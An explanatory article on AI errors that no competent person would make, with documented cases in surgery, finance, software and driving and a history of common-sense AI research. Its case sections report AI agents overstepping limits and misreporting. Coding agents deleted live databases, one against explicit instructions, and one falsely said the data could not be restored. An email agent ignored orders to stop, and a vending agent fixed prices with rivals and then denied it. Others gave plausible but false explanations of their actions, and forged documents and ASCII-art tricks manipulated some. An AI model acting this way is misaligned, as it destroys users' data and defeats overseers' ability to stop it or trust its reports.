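# Errors by AI systems that no human would make, and whether common sense can prevent them

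## What counts as an error no human would make

An image classifier identified the right breed in 93 percent of photographs of cats and dogs, but it labelled one Chihuahua an Abyssinian cat. A person might confuse two breeds of terrier but would not mistake a dog for a cat.

A non-human error is a mistake that a person competent at the task would almost never make in the same situation. These errors occur across machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Both image classifiers and language models, the neural networks behind chatbots that learn by predicting text, make them. The errors are puzzling because many of these systems do better than people on average. They also matter in practice because people now use these systems in medicine, finance, software and transport. Researchers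 disagree about the cause, and above all about whether machines need something like human common sense to avoid such errors.

### The definition

Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, builds on a definition that she and the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates published in 2022. Suppose a person and a machine answer the same yes-or-no question about the same items. Let S be the items for which the true answer is yes, T the items to which the machine answers yes, and E the items to which the person answers yes. The non-human errors M are those that the machine makes and the person does not:

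M = (T ∩ Eᶜ ∩ Sᶜ) ∪ (Tᶜ ∩ E ∩ S)

The raised c means "everything outside the set". The left-hand bracket holds the machine's false alarms, where it alone answers yes but the correct answer is no. The right-hand bracket holds its misses, where it alone answers no but the correct answer is yes.

Read literally, this definition is too broad. If the person is a dog breeder, M includes every pair of breeds that the machine confuses and the breeder does not, however understandable the mistake. Estévez Almenzar therefore used a narrower rule in her own test. She ran an image classifier called Big Transfer on 3,312 photographs of 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds, and counted an error as non-human only if the classifier mistook a dog for a cat or a cat for a dog. Of its 241 errors, 8 were of this kind, a little over 3 percent. No volunteers labeled the same photographs. She assumed that people do not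 confuse cats with dogs, which is surely right, and treated the count as a lower bound.

In harder tasks it is less obvious what "a person" would do. Machine-learning researchers often quote a human error rate of 5.1 percent on a standard image-recognition test, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that such figures come from ad-hoc procedures applied to particular groups of people. For *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo asked three volunteers about each pair of faces. The volunteers agreed with one another no better than chance on the pairs that the software had got wrong. For items like those, whether an error fits the definition depends heavily on who counts as "competent".

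### Frequency, harm and strangeness

How often a system errs, how much damage an error does and how odd the error looks are separate matters. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay on the security of AI systems, argue that oddness, rather than frequency or severity, sets machine mistakes apart. Their medical examples support this. Hospital staff write on limbs before an operation and count the instruments after it because people do cut into the wrong side of the body and leave things inside patients. Humans therefore also make catastrophic errors, meaning single mistakes whose harm is very large or cannot be undone, whatever the average performance.

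Filing a Chihuahua under cats in someone's photo album is strange but harmless. The AI agent Lobstar Wilde made an error that was both strange and harmful when it sent a stranger its entire fund instead of a small gift. The harm is clear in the reports of injuries in sinus surgery that involved AI-assisted navigation, but they don't settle whether a human guide would have made the same mistake. *Wizard of Errors* (2023) uses the term "wild errors" for predictions that seem unrelated to the right answer, whether or not they cause harm.

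Researchers often conflate the three. Estévez Almenzar thinks it reasonable to expect the harmful errors to be the atypical ones, since people find those hard to explain or control. She compares two signs in a lift. One reads "Works 99% of the time", and the other adds that when the lift fails, it stops. The failure rate is the same, but more people would ride with the second sign because they can judge what a failure would mean. This is a reason to want to know the consequences of an error, but it does not show that atypical errors have worse consequences.

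In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) further blur the distinction between human and non-human errors. For photographs of skin lesions, they define an error as non-human if it mistakes benign for malignant or the reverse. They grant that people make some of these errors too, but reply that their method targets harmful errors anyway. The label "non-human" therefore describes harm, and only roughly, because it puts a missed cancer and a false alarm in the same class.

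Their animal experiment is more useful for separating how often non-human errors happen from what defines them. They used an older type of classifier and 18,500 web pictures of the same 37 breeds. Of the classifier's 4,280 errors, 1,843 (43 percent) confused a cat with a dog, compared with Estévez Almenzar's 3 percent. The pictures were probably harder as well, so the gap has more than one cause, but the definition doesn't require non-human errors to be rare.

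A single success rate does not show what kinds of errors a system makes. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked on Twitter whether people would want to outlaw an AI surgeon that succeeds in 90 percent of operations when a human surgeon succeeds in 80 percent. In *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, Baeza-Yates answered that no rational patient would choose on an average alone. Patients would need to know how the failures depend on the difficulty of the case and on how closely they resemble the people in the training data.

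### Scattered and confident

Schneier and Sanders find machine mistakes weird mostly because of their pattern. People make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Most people fail at calculus, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they usually have some doubt about the answers they get wrong, since those who cannot do calculus tend to say so. On this account, language models' mistakes are spread evenly across subjects. A model might be as likely to get an integral wrong as to output that cabbages eat goats, and its wrong answers are worded as confidently as its right ones.

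This matters because ordinary safeguards assume that errors follow the human pattern. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes if they do one job for too long. An examiner can find a student's weak topic with a few questions, and a colleague who says "I'm not sure" prompts others to check. Such checks are much less useful if errors are scattered and come with no sign of doubt. A manager who has seen a model correctly explain what makes a product profitable still cannot be sure, in Schneier and Sanders's words, that "it won't forget what money is". Other checks work better on machines than on people, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers.

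Schneier and Sanders concede that several kinds of AI error resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a question can swing a model's answer, as they can in opinion polls. Models tend to fall back on names that were common in their training text, which looks like the human tendency to use whatever comes to mind first. Some lose track of the middle of long documents. Many of the tricks that get a model to break its rules are old confidence tricks, such as pretending to be someone else or claiming that the request is a joke. Others would not fool a person. One group got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the key words as pictures made of typed symbols.

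The contrast is a generalisation from early 2025, and the essay gives no counts to support it. Its claim about confidence also fits some systems better than others. Estévez Almenzar's classifier gave a 46 percent probability that the Chihuahua was an Abyssinian cat, but when it mistook a Bengal cat for a Chihuahua, the probability was 21 percent, barely ahead of its next guess. Someone who saw only the label would not know the probability was so low. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a way to test the broader claim. A program receives errors on reasoning tasks and has to predict which came from people and which from large reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The score is the chance that, on a given task, the program ranks a machine's error as more machine-like than a person's.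 A score of one half would mean that the program cannot tell the two apart.

### Common sense

People usually say a machine lacks common sense when it makes such an error. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that nearly all adults share, and the ability to apply that knowledge unprompted. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, stressed the ability to apply the knowledge. At the end of the 1950s, he defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what someone tells it.

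In *AI's hardest problem?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis start from the basic things one expects any ordinary person to know. Their first example is that people don't like losing their money. In a longer paper from 2015, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, they observe that nobody who runs out of lettuce considers cutting up a polyester shirt for the salad. They also imagine a guest asking a robot waiter for a glass of wine. The robot should not pour if the glass is broken or has a dead cockroach at the bottom, even though no guest would mention cockroaches when ordering. A hidden constraint is a requirement that a request leaves unstated because any person would assume it. A large share of the non-human errors made by language models involve breaking such a constraint.

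A system can have a piece of knowledge and fail to use it at the right moment. Davis's survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* describes an old research programme that engineered knowledge and its use separately. Researchers wrote the knowledge down as statements in a logical language, and a separate inference process drew conclusions from it. The separation is harder to see in a language model because nobody has written the knowledge down. When a user asks, a model might correctly answer that people do not give strangers everything they own, and then fail to use that knowledge while filling in a payment form.

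A correct answer may not show knowledge. In June 2015 Google Translate correctly put "The telephone is working" into German with the verb for functioning properly. Given "The telephone on the desk is working", it chose the verb for labouring. According to Davis and Marcus, the program relied on which words tend to occur close together, and three extra words were enough to stop it connecting "telephone" with "working". Translation software has improved enormously since then, but the example still shows why a correct answer to the easy version of a question is weak evidence of knowledge.

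### Training and agents

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train it, developers give it examples with known answers, measure how far its output is from each answer, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers slightly so that the average distance, called the loss, goes down. They repeat this millions of times.

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which for one example equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This loss does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. Suppose two classifiers are given a photo of a Chihuahua, and each gives "Chihuahua" a probability of 0.1. The first puts the remaining 0.9 on a miniature pinscher, a similar small dog, and the second puts it on an Abyssinian cat. Both have the same loss, −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. This is what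 Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates mean when they write that standard training treats all misclassifications equally.

Classifiers tend to confuse things that look alike, since similar pictures produce similar outputs. This is a by-product of learning, and it holds only as far as the model relies on features like those people use. A model may learn any feature that lowers its average error in training. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of classifiers that label dogs in snow as wolves, because wolves in the training photographs often stood in snow. An error that occurs only once in ten thousand examples barely changes the average, even if it would do more harm in use than all the others together.

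Developers can change the objective if they can say which errors are worse. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates kept the original model unchanged and added small programs that detect probable cross-category errors and switch the answer to the other category. Dangerous errors on the skin-lesion images fell by 34 percent. But people had to define the categories beforehand, and nobody has a list of every absurd thing a language model might write.

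Language models are first trained with the same kind of loss, applied to predicting the next fragment of text. Later training rewards answers that human raters approve of. Schneier and Sanders suggest using this later stage to penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily than ordinary ones, though raters can only penalise mistakes they see.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. Software around the model checks its output for commands in a set format, such as one to delete a file or pay an account, carries them out, and returns the results to the model as new text. This cycle repeats until the task ends. A wrong figure in a conversation appears on the screen, where the user may notice the mistake, but an agent can put the same figure into a payment and send the money before anyone reads it.

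### Blunders and unwanted goals

An AI system blunders when it fails at its own task, as when an agent sets out to give a small gift and hands over the whole fund. Some alarming behaviour is of a different kind, in which the system competently does something nobody wanted it to do.

Davis and Marcus's second robot, which cleans houses, can illustrate both. They write that when a cat runs in front of it, the robot should not run the cat over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf. If the robot shelves the cat because it mistook the animal for a cushion, it has made an error that better perception would prevent. If it recognizes the cat but locks it out permanently because cats shed hair, it is competently pursuing clean floors, and better perception would only make it more effective.

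The line between a blunder and an unwanted goal depends on what one takes the task to be. If the task is whatever the owner meant, both robots failed. If it is to minimise the quantity the designers specified, the robot that locked the cat out succeeded. A system with an unwanted goal may therefore make no mistakes in pursuing it. The non-human errors discussed so far are blunders, judged against what the person who set the task evidently meant.

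### Four views

Explanations for such blunders fall into four groups, though one incident can fit several. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) list 28 factors in a system's inputs, processing and outputs for tracing how it failed.

- Machines lack common sense and will go on making absurd errors until researchers build it in, a problem that Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, writing with Davis, still counts as central.
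- Common sense is something a model can learn, and with enough data and training the absurd errors will dwindle.
- Models learn features that predict the right answer in training without being what makes it right, and they fail in strange ways once those features and the right answer come apart.
- Every decision-maker errs, and the fault lies with the people who put a system with unfamiliar failings into a position where one mistake can do great damage and nothing stands in its way.

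## Documented cases in surgery, finance, software and driving

The evidence about individual errors varies greatly in quality. Government investigators have reconstructed some car crashes down to what the software calculated in each fraction of a second. The main source for most agent failures is a post by the agent's owner, which often includes the agent's own explanation. The best-known surgical injuries are documented only in unconfirmed reports and two lawsuits.

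### Surgery

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during operations such as sinuplasty, in which they inflate a small balloon to widen the opening of a blocked sinus. In 2021 Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson unit that sold the system, announced that TruDi now used machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

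Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and after the change. The agency received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before it, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after a major artery was damaged.

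Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022, and her lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify these claims, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

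The reports cannot settle this, partly because nobody has published how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons used it ten times as often after 2021, an unchanged failure rate would have produced ten times as many reports. Publicity about AI may also have led people to report faults they would once have ignored. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and many lack detail. Surgeons also injure arteries and puncture skulls without AI.

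Even a real rise in failures would not show that machine learning caused it. Acclarent described features that label anatomy and plot routes, but most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument. A hardware fault or an unrelated software change could also cause errors in that position. The two lawsuits are not independent evidence either, because the same surgeon performed both operations. An investigator would need the system's logs from each operation and a comparison with similar operations done without the AI features.

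Reports of AI errors are not always confirmed. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all the reports and concluded that its device had missed one event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but it was judging its own product and declined to explain each incident fully. The oddest error in the Reuters investigation comes from prenatal ultrasound. According to a June 2025 report, software called Sonio Detect mislabelled fetal structures and associated them with the wrong body parts. A trained sonographer would rarely do that. The report mentions no harm to a patient, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, says the report does not indicate a safety issue.

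Human surgeons make errors that look just as absurd. *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery* (Kwaan et al., 2006) estimated from insurers' records that surgeons operate on the wrong site about once in 113,000 operations, excluding spine surgery. In August 2024, a Florida surgeon removed a man's liver instead of his spleen, and the man died. State health officials suspended the surgeon's licence. If software had confused the two organs, people would probably cite the error as a standard example of a machine lacking common sense.

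TruDi only advises a surgeon, who holds the instruments. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University went further in 2025 with SRT-H, a robot that learned part of a gallbladder removal from recordings of the procedure. One neural network chooses the next step and writes it as a short instruction in plain English, and a second turns the instruction into movements. The first can also issue corrections when a movement goes wrong. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders without human help. It completed all eight procedures, though more slowly than a surgeon. The organs came from dead pigs, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing. Eight procedures are also far too few to reveal an error that happens once in a thousand operations, let alone once in 113,000.

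### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL). He ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to a user's files and accounts. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* says Pash told the agent to become a millionaire and make no mistakes, but Pash, writing as pashpashpash, says in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that he told it to be itself and have fun.

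Strangers soon created a crypto token named after the agent and put 5 percent of the supply in its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged online, usually with a mocking remark. One user asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and then sent him every token it had, about 52.4 million. SolanaFloor valued them at $441,000, and Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, at roughly $250,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for about $40,000, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens.

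Pash attributes the error to the agent's loss of memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nearly fills the window, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important facts to files and then replaces the older messages with a summary. Neither step happened that morning. A tool name longer than 200 characters had made the whole conversation unusable, so Pash started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading the old messages. The agent resumed its habit of paying beggars but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. After buying more, it checked its balance, saw 52 million and assumed they all came from the new purchase.

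This explains why the agent did not expect to own the tokens, but not why it accepted the number. At SolanaFloor's valuation, a token cost just under one cent, so $300 would have bought about 36,000. A person who had just spent $300 and found 52 million tokens would wonder where the rest came from, even with no memory of receiving them.

Other explanations are weaker. Sikder reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent 52,439,000, a slip of three decimal places. But the agent sent its entire balance, so the intended gift would have had to be, by coincidence, exactly one thousandth of that balance. It seems more likely that somebody calculated the "intended" figure from the amount sent. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that the agent blamed its own arithmetic. An entry in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* says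 the agent misread the request, but the entry is labelled as AI-generated and gives no evidence.

Some traders suspected the mistake was a stunt. It made the agent famous, and Pash said the token's price recovered within an hour. Trading fees then helped lift the wallet above $300,000. Pash had also argued publicly that developers should give agents desires rather than tell them what not to do. Public transaction records confirm the transfer and the sale, but not why the agent sent the tokens. SolanaFloor and MEXC report the suspicion but offer no evidence that Pash staged anything.

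People also send absurd sums by accident. In 2021 an employee of the exchange Crypto.com, refunding an Australian customer 100 Australian dollars, typed an account number into the field for the amount and sent about 10.5 million. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. To keep the loan's principal inside the bank, an employee had to fill in three boxes on a payment screen, but he filled in only one. Two colleagues approved the payment. A federal judge at first let some of the lenders keep about $500 million, partly because he thought it would have been nearly irrational for them to suspect such a bank of so large a mistake. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2022.

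The Citibank staff misunderstood a confusing screen and believed the money was staying in the bank. Lobstar Wilde read the balance correctly but drew a conclusion from it that its own purchase a moment earlier should have ruled out.

### Project Vend and its successors

The AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler.

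Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by an AI agent, Claudius, that lost money in ways a human manager would probably have avoided. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others requested them too. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without looking up what they cost, then sold many at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount although they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was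 offering them again within days.

At the end of March it reported a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee called Sarah. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent many emails to the company's security staff.

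Anthropic attributes much of the poor trading to inadequate instructions and tools, and speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too ready to give customers what they asked for. It does not know what caused the blazer episode. Soft-hearted human shopkeepers also give in to customers who press for discounts, but a person would not sincerely claim to have visited a cartoon family's house unless they were ill.

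For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled the number of refunds, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

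Claudius remained easy to exploit. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the chief executive agent, staff persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Both agents also approved a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, though few human shopkeepers would have known that either.

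Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tested both versions more aggressively in late 2025. One reporter cited an invented company rule and told the first version to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and told a colleague it had left cash for her beside the machine. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The second version resisted for longer, until a reporter showed it a forged record of a board meeting that suspended all for-profit sales. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the growing conversation had filled the context window and made the agent lose track of its goals. They also said the model had fewer protections than the public version of Claude. Forged documents fool people too, but a human manager would have phoned a board member before giving away the stock.

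On April 10, 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna ran on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had $100,000, a debit card and instructions to turn a profit. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by The Star, reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also kept buying candles, and it confused the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. The founders were unimpressed with Luna's memory, and it seems to have lost track of why it ordered the seat covers. The shop had lost $13,000 by the time of the article, but with rent of $7,500 a month and three employees, a new shop could lose that much without any strange mistakes.

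Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. It also persuaded rival agents to fix prices, sent them to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. Nobody wanted it to use these tactics, but they were competent ways to pursue profit rather than blunders. GPT-5.1 did blunder when it paid a supplier before agreeing on an order and then found that the supplier had gone out of business.

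### Software

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, it ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live data and the recent backups. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent deleted it in nine seconds with a single command.

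Railway confirms that the agent found a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, in a file on disk and used it to send a delete command through Railway's programming interface. That interface deleted data immediately and permanently, while a person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed this arrangement more than the model. Railway's tokens had broad permissions that let the agent reach from the test system into the live one, and Railway stored the backups on the volume they were supposed to protect.

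It is less certain why the agent thought deletion would help. When questioned afterwards, it wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. The text shows that the model could state the rules when asked, but it cannot establish what led to the deletion.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. A later forum post by docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, explains that Railway recovered the data from disaster backups, which it keeps at another location whether or not customers have arranged their own. The poster had also lost a live database and wanted Railway to search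 the same backups.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made a similar mistake with the same command. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer reports having two conflicting volumes and accidentally deleting the one with the live data. The post does not mention an AI tool, though it does not rule one out. Railway replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the command deletes permanently and that its documentation contains a warning. A human certainly made the error in a 2017 case at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. An engineer working late on a database fault erased a directory on the main server instead of the secondary one. GitLab lost about six hours of data and discovered that several of its backup methods had not been working.

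These engineers meant to delete something and chose the wrong target, whereas nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. A competent engineer with a login problem in a test system would be very unlikely to pick up a stray password and erase a disk without checking what was on it. Railway's setup explains why the damage was so great, and a human slip would have caused just as much.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent sold by the company Replit. He had told the agent repeatedly, in capital letters, to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The agent said it had "panicked" when a query returned no results, but this is poor evidence of the cause,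 because the phrase comes from human stories about accidents. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Until then, an agent working on unfinished code could change the data that the finished application was using.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that she had connected to her email. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger and, by her account, filled the context window. OpenClaw then summarised the conversation and left out the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails in bulk and kept going despite her messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut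 it down there. A human assistant might also forget the instruction, but would still know that people generally want to be asked before someone empties their inbox, and would stop when the owner objected.

Most such errors do little damage. In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs after his agent put four cartons of 18 in an online shopping cart. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reproduces part of the conversation. The agent first said that it could find no note explaining the choice, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list. Smith replied that there was no such line, and the agent agreed that it had added the eggs for no reason. By the agent's account Smith had checked out the cart himself, so he had a chance to notice the cartons. A person shopping online from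 a list might order the wrong quantity, but would hardly add four cartons of something that was not on it. The agent's plausible but false explanation is also a reason to distrust the explanations in the other cases.

### Driving

Investigators know much more about how automated cars fail, because the cars record what their software detects and decides. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

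The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before briefly switching to "bicycle". The software predicted an object's path from its class and previous positions, but it discarded those positions each time the class changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along a lane, while she walked steadily across the road. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

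The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and when the delay ended it was too late to prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Human drivers also hit pedestrians on dark roads, usually because they see them too late or not at all, but Uber's software detected this pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash. A driver unsure whether a shape ahead was a person or a bicycle would still remember that it had been moving across the road, and would slow down.

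In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and drove off. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, and it was programmed to clear the lane after a minor collision of that kind so that the car would not block traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the woman's legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras but that the software had not kept track of her. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and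 would not have driven on without checking. Few people would lose track of someone they had just seen fall in front of the car, although drivers do sometimes drag a pedestrian without realising it. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo taxi that stopped for a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus had been partly blocking a driveway and the car could not see the lights or the sign from its angle. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 further violations by Waymo cars that its bus cameras had recorded.

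Waymo updated the software in November and in December announced a formal recall of about 3,000 cars. The Austin district continued to report violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt.

Surveys by state school-transport officials suggest that human drivers in the United States also pass stopped school buses illegally, tens of millions of times in a school year. Many are impatient or distracted, and a fine may make an individual driver more careful. Waymo's cars share their software, so the whole fleet had the same fault, and the first repair did not fully fix it in any of them.

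## The view that common sense must be built in

Waymo's first attempt to correct how its cars behave around school buses did not fully work. Human drivers can usually cope with a bus stopped at an odd angle, even if they have never seen one like it, because they know that buses carry children and that children run into roads. Many researchers conclude that a machine also needs general knowledge of how the world works, in a form it can reason with, and that it will not get this by learning patterns in text or pixels. Some want people to write the knowledge down in logic. Others, led by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, want machines to learn it from video, using networks that predict what will happen rather than which word comes next.

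### The Advice Taker

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which had not been built. It would hold its knowledge as sentences in formal logic, draw conclusions from them, and act whenever a conclusion was an instruction. Anyone could improve it by telling it something new, without understanding how it worked.

In McCarthy's example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts about where things are:

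at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)

The program also has a general rule that if one place is inside a second and the second is inside a third, the first is inside the third. Other rules let a person walk between any two points in a walkable place and, once he is in the car, drive between any two points in a drivable place. His home is walkable and the county is drivable. He must drive to reach the airport, which requires being at the car, so he must first walk to it. The program therefore derives do(go(desk, car, walking)). Much the same reasoning settles whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, a question that many language models got wrong.

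The logician Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, said McCarthy's proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In McCarthy's example, a program deduces that a man should drive to the airport. Bar-Hillel objected that the man might find a taxi cheaper or cancel his flight, and that the premises left out the current time and the departure time. His most serious objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few that mattered, and he doubted that any program could do this for every problem.

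McCarthy replied that he meant to illustrate a kind of reasoning, not to solve a practical travel problem. He wanted general rules because a machine without them would need a separate sentence for every pair of places in the county. He agreed that real problems would need a far more complex model, but he thought the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that the complexity would be easy to add once they were solved. Decades of later work suggest that Bar-Hillel was closer to the truth about the complexity.

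### What changes, what stays the same and what could go wrong

When the man walks to his car, the program uses a rule to infer that he is now at the car. But it has no rule for inferring that the car is still at home, or that his ticket is still in his pocket. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged, which researchers call the frame problem. A program that covers 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties of the world could need nearly 100,000 statements, almost all of them specifying that a particular action doesn't change a particular property.

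Raymond Reiter published a much more compact solution in 1991. Designers write one statement for each property F, which covers every action a:

F holds after a ⟺ a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false

This cuts the 100,000 statements to 1,000, but only if the designers know every action that can affect each property. They can also make the system discard information that is still true. For example, Uber's software discarded an object's past positions each time it changed the object's label, although relabelling a pedestrian does not change where she has been.

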